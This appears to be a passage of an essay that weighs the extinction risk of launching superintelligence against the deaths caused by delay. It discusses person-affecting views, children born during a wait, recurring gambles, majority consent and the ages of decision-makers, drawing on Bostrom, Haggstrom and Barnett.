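Suppose people with 40 years left have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to live 1,400 years. If they value all years equally, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 3.4% for that chance. If ten earlier generations had each taken this bet, there would have been about a 29% chance of human extinction and less than a 1% chance that any of them got the long lives. An extinction in any of those generations would have killed the ancestors of everyone now alive. A defender of the bet can reply that people who value distant years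 less would accept a much smaller risk, and that no earlier generation had such an option. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the gamble would have been wrong, as most of us think it would have been.

The defenders also appealed to how people behave. One commenter argued that most people care mainly about those now alive, noting that birth rates are falling almost everywhere, that politicians mostly debate the lives of current citizens, and that people keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite decades of warnings. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on problems like nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population. Governments' net spending on future generations may even be negative, since they leave them large debts.

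Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. He thinks almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily into old age. He also thinks that governments focus on the near term because the distant future is hard to predict, but that extinction's effect on a country is perfectly predictable.

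Habryka is right about this distinction, which weakens the evidence from birth rates. A couple who stop at one child show that they don't feel bound to create more people. They may still want other people to have children, and it would be strange to infer that they wouldn't mind if everyone stopped having them.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber produced the most direct evidence in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought we should prevent extinction, but they didn't see a bigger difference between losing most people and losing everyone than between losing nobody and losing most people.

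The defenders cite this finding as evidence that people don't give much weight to humanity's long future. But more participants found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm to living people, or when the researchers told them that the future would be good. Participants may have been too focused on billions of violent deaths to consider much else. The study suggests that people care about the future once they think about it, though it doesn't show how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

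If the 80-year-old values humanity's survival as highly as her own very long life, whether or not she lives to see it, her best wait rises from 3 years to about 6. If she values it more than about twice that much, she does best to wait until almost no extinction risk is left, although she will be long dead by then. This ignores other dangers to humanity during the wait. Her preference is that of an existing person, and she can hold it without giving any weight to people who don't exist. Someone can therefore accept the person-affecting view and still reject Bostrom's dates.

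A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model also tested what happens if people would give up half their life expectancy, rather than the tenth described earlier. The best delay then becomes at least 28 years in every scenario. With a starting risk of 50%, people could still expect at least 349 years of life. But these are averages for someone with 40 years left. An 80-year-old would have to live to at least 108 to benefit, so the same delay would remove nearly all her chance of doing so.

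Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, criticises the opposite mistake. If every possible future person counts, and there could be 10^23 of them, then the eight billion people now alive count for almost nothing in comparison, and almost any delay is worth a tiny cut in the risk. Barnett also argues that the usual argument for this view applies better to an asteroid than to AI, because AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build a civilization of their own. Someone who wants conscious minds of some kind to fill the universe might take comfort from this, but the grandmother probably wouldn't, because she wants her descendants to live.

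Barnett's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people would die during those ten years. He opposes delay largely because he believes that the risk is very low and that waiting would hardly reduce it.

### A gamble that could come round again

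If the world accepts a 1% risk of extinction each year for the sake of faster progress, its chance of extinction within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Critics use this figure against anyone who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the extinction risk by more than one percentage point.

The arithmetic is correct, but that rule doesn't require a new gamble every year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by five points, so under the rule the world waits, and it keeps waiting for about 15 years. By then the risk is about 10% and another year would cut it by only one point, so the world stops waiting and takes that risk once.

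The rule does much worse when safety work is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% of its value a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, and following the rule means launching immediately. This seems a better objection to the rule than the 63% figure.

How long to wait depends heavily on how much extinction risk people would accept to avoid a year's delay. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who counts only deaths, and thinks successful AI would prevent all of them, might accept about 0.8 percentage points. Participants in the debate who tried to estimate what ordinary values would support have suggested figures from one point to a hundredth of a point. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, a figure of one point means waiting 15 years, a tenth of a point means 37 years, and a hundredth means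 59.

Whether people face the same gamble again after a launch depends on what the launch achieves. If it brings full rejuvenation, they will have much less to gain by rushing the next dangerous technology. With a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400, they might accept a 0.07% risk to avoid a year's delay. Even if they accepted that risk every year, the total risk over a century would be about 7%, not 63%.

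But if the launch only slows ageing, old people will still be dying, and they will have the same hope from the next, more powerful system, at a similar risk. The gamble might also recur before anyone reaches superintelligence, because companies release new models several times a year. Bostrom assumes a single launch only for simplicity. Fifteen releases, each with a 1% risk of extinction, would carry a total risk of 14%. Judging each release separately, and finding each one worth the risk, could lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

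### Children born before the launch

A view that counts only people now alive also leaves out those born while we wait. If governments decided today to launch in 27 years, the date that suits the 20-year-old, about 3.5 billion people would be born before then, at the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year.

A view that considers only people alive when the decision is made gives no weight to those born between the decision and the launch. A ten-year-old killed by a failed launch in 2053 would count for nothing, while the 47-year-old beside her would count fully. Few people could accept that. By the launch, the ten-year-old would be as real as anyone else, and her complaint would be at least as strong.

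The view could be changed to count everyone who will be alive at the launch, including children born before then. But counting those children's deaths and not their lives gives an odd result. A launch in 27 years with a 2.9% extinction risk means about 100 million expected deaths among people who don't exist yet. The view would count these deaths against waiting, even though a failed launch today would mean that none of those children ever lived. Giving them credit for the years they live before the launch would remove this oddity, but the view would then count the lives of possible people, which it was meant to avoid.

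Some philosophers would count only people who will exist whatever we choose. That doesn't help much here, because almost nobody born more than a few years from now would exist on every option. As Parfit pointed out, who comes into existence depends on exactly when each couple conceives. A decision about superintelligence would change the lives of nearly everyone, and so which children they have.

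New generations would also want to reopen the decision. Bostrom's formula would still lead to a launch if people reran it each year, because the recommended wait shrinks as the risk falls. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years a year later. This answers one reader's objection that a model which counts only the living would recommend the same delay every time anyone ran it, and so would never reach a launch.

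The objection does hold for a population in which young people keep replacing old ones. After 27 years, today's 20-year-old is 47 and would do best if the launch happened then. But people who are 20 by then have very little ordinary risk of dying, and under the waiting rule they would do best to wait another nine years. If the launch had to suit whoever was 20 at the time, it would come after 41 years, when the risk from launching had fallen below 0.7%. If it had to suit ten-year-olds, it would come after about 59 years.

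Today's old people can reasonably complain about this. Each new group of young people has a good reason to wait a little longer, and the delay harms those who run out of time. Counting people as they are born is much more defensible than ignoring them, but without some limit it permanently favors the youngest.

### Who may accept the risk

Haggstrom thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he calls "a bit much", and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom's answer to Kulveit applies here too: one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and the process that actually decides will probably not be the most legitimate one. That is a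 fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand for consent.

A majority vote would favor older people, because the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18 can't vote in most countries. If everyone had a vote and followed the waiting rule, with American death rates and a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the median voter would be a little over 30 and would want to launch after 22 or 23 years. If only adults voted, the median voter would be in her early forties and would want to launch after about 18 years. Requiring a larger majority would protect the young as well as show wider agreement. With a two-thirds threshold among adults, the launch would come after about 21 years, because the last votes needed would come from people in their thirties.

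The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should vote on behalf of their children. In a vote on an AI launch, this would protect children somewhat, since parents usually care a great deal about whether their children survive. But a parent who is ill has a strong interest of her own in an early launch, and she would also cast her child's vote.

Even a large majority doesn't consent on behalf of the people who voted no. A patient's consent makes surgery permissible because she is the one who might die. If 70% of people accept a launch, the other 30% face the same risk without having agreed to it. Democracies impose risks on minorities all the time, but the risks are usually smaller, and the losers can try to reverse the policy at the next election.

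Delay raises the same question. If most people voted to wait, some 80-year-olds who wanted the launch would die without it, and they wouldn't have agreed to that either. Whether this wrongs them depends on whether delay harms people or only withholds a benefit, which commenters on Bostrom's paper debated. One said that anyone who stopped a cure from being developed would have harmed him if he then died of cancer. Another replied that patients have no right to discoveries nobody has made yet. On this view, a scientist who retires early doesn't harm the people her research might have saved, and even forcing her to retire would wrong only her.

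The second commenter seems closer to the truth about medicine that doesn't exist. If the government withheld a finished treatment, the 80-year-old would have a much stronger complaint. Withholding a superintelligence that has already been built is an intermediate case. It might produce the treatment, but using it would endanger everyone else, and people don't normally have a right to be saved by a method that might kill their neighbours. So a vote for delay needs less justification than a vote for launch, though the deaths that delay allows still count.

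### The age of the people in charge

A few company heads and politicians will probably make the decisions about superintelligence. Bostrom worries that they might put off the launch forever, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but balks every time she reaches the edge. People often dread an immediate harm far more than a distant one, so these leaders may postpone the launch each time its date arrives.

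Delay could also lengthen without any such weakness. If the people deciding are never very old or very sick, each group can rationally prefer to wait, and a younger group may replace them before the wait is over. Under the waiting rule, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, a single 50-year-old would launch after about 15 years, while a committee whose members are always 50 would launch after about 25. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the single 50-year-old would launch after 10 years and the committee after about 58.

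That delay is very long but not permanent, because under the rule even a committee that never ages launches once further safety work brings too little improvement. Permanent delay would require either hesitation like the swimmer's or a committee that gave weight to humanity's future as well as to its members' own lives. In the latter case, it might be the right decision. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless delay, and that the danger is greater if a single dominant company or an international body controls the timing.

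There is an opposite worry about old leaders. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. On American death rates, a 72-year-old who cared only about his own survival would do best to wait about six years before launching if the risk started at 50%. He should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 18%, while the 20-year-olds he governs should refuse one at any risk above 0.7%.

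There is no public evidence that any leader has set AI policy to lengthen his own life, and age is a poor guide to what people in charge do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is 41. By the waiting rule he should want to wait about 18 years, yet his company has spent years competing to build these systems quickly. Profit, ambition and the fear that a rival will get there first seem to explain this better than his life expectancy does. It is still reasonable to worry about old leaders, because one old ruler with few checks on his power could act on his own interest much more easily than a parliament with members of many ages could.

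Who decides on a pause also affects how it ends. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses its lead over rivals to do extra safety work, which ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if public anger at AI brings it about, and a strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent.

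But in the kind of pause he likes best, the public has the least say, because the managers of one company choose how long it lasts and how much risk remains when it ends. A global agreement comes closest to the consent that Haggstrom asks for, but an 80-year-old is also most likely to die waiting under one. A fixed end date that governments could extend only by a new vote would reduce that danger without leaving the choice to the company.
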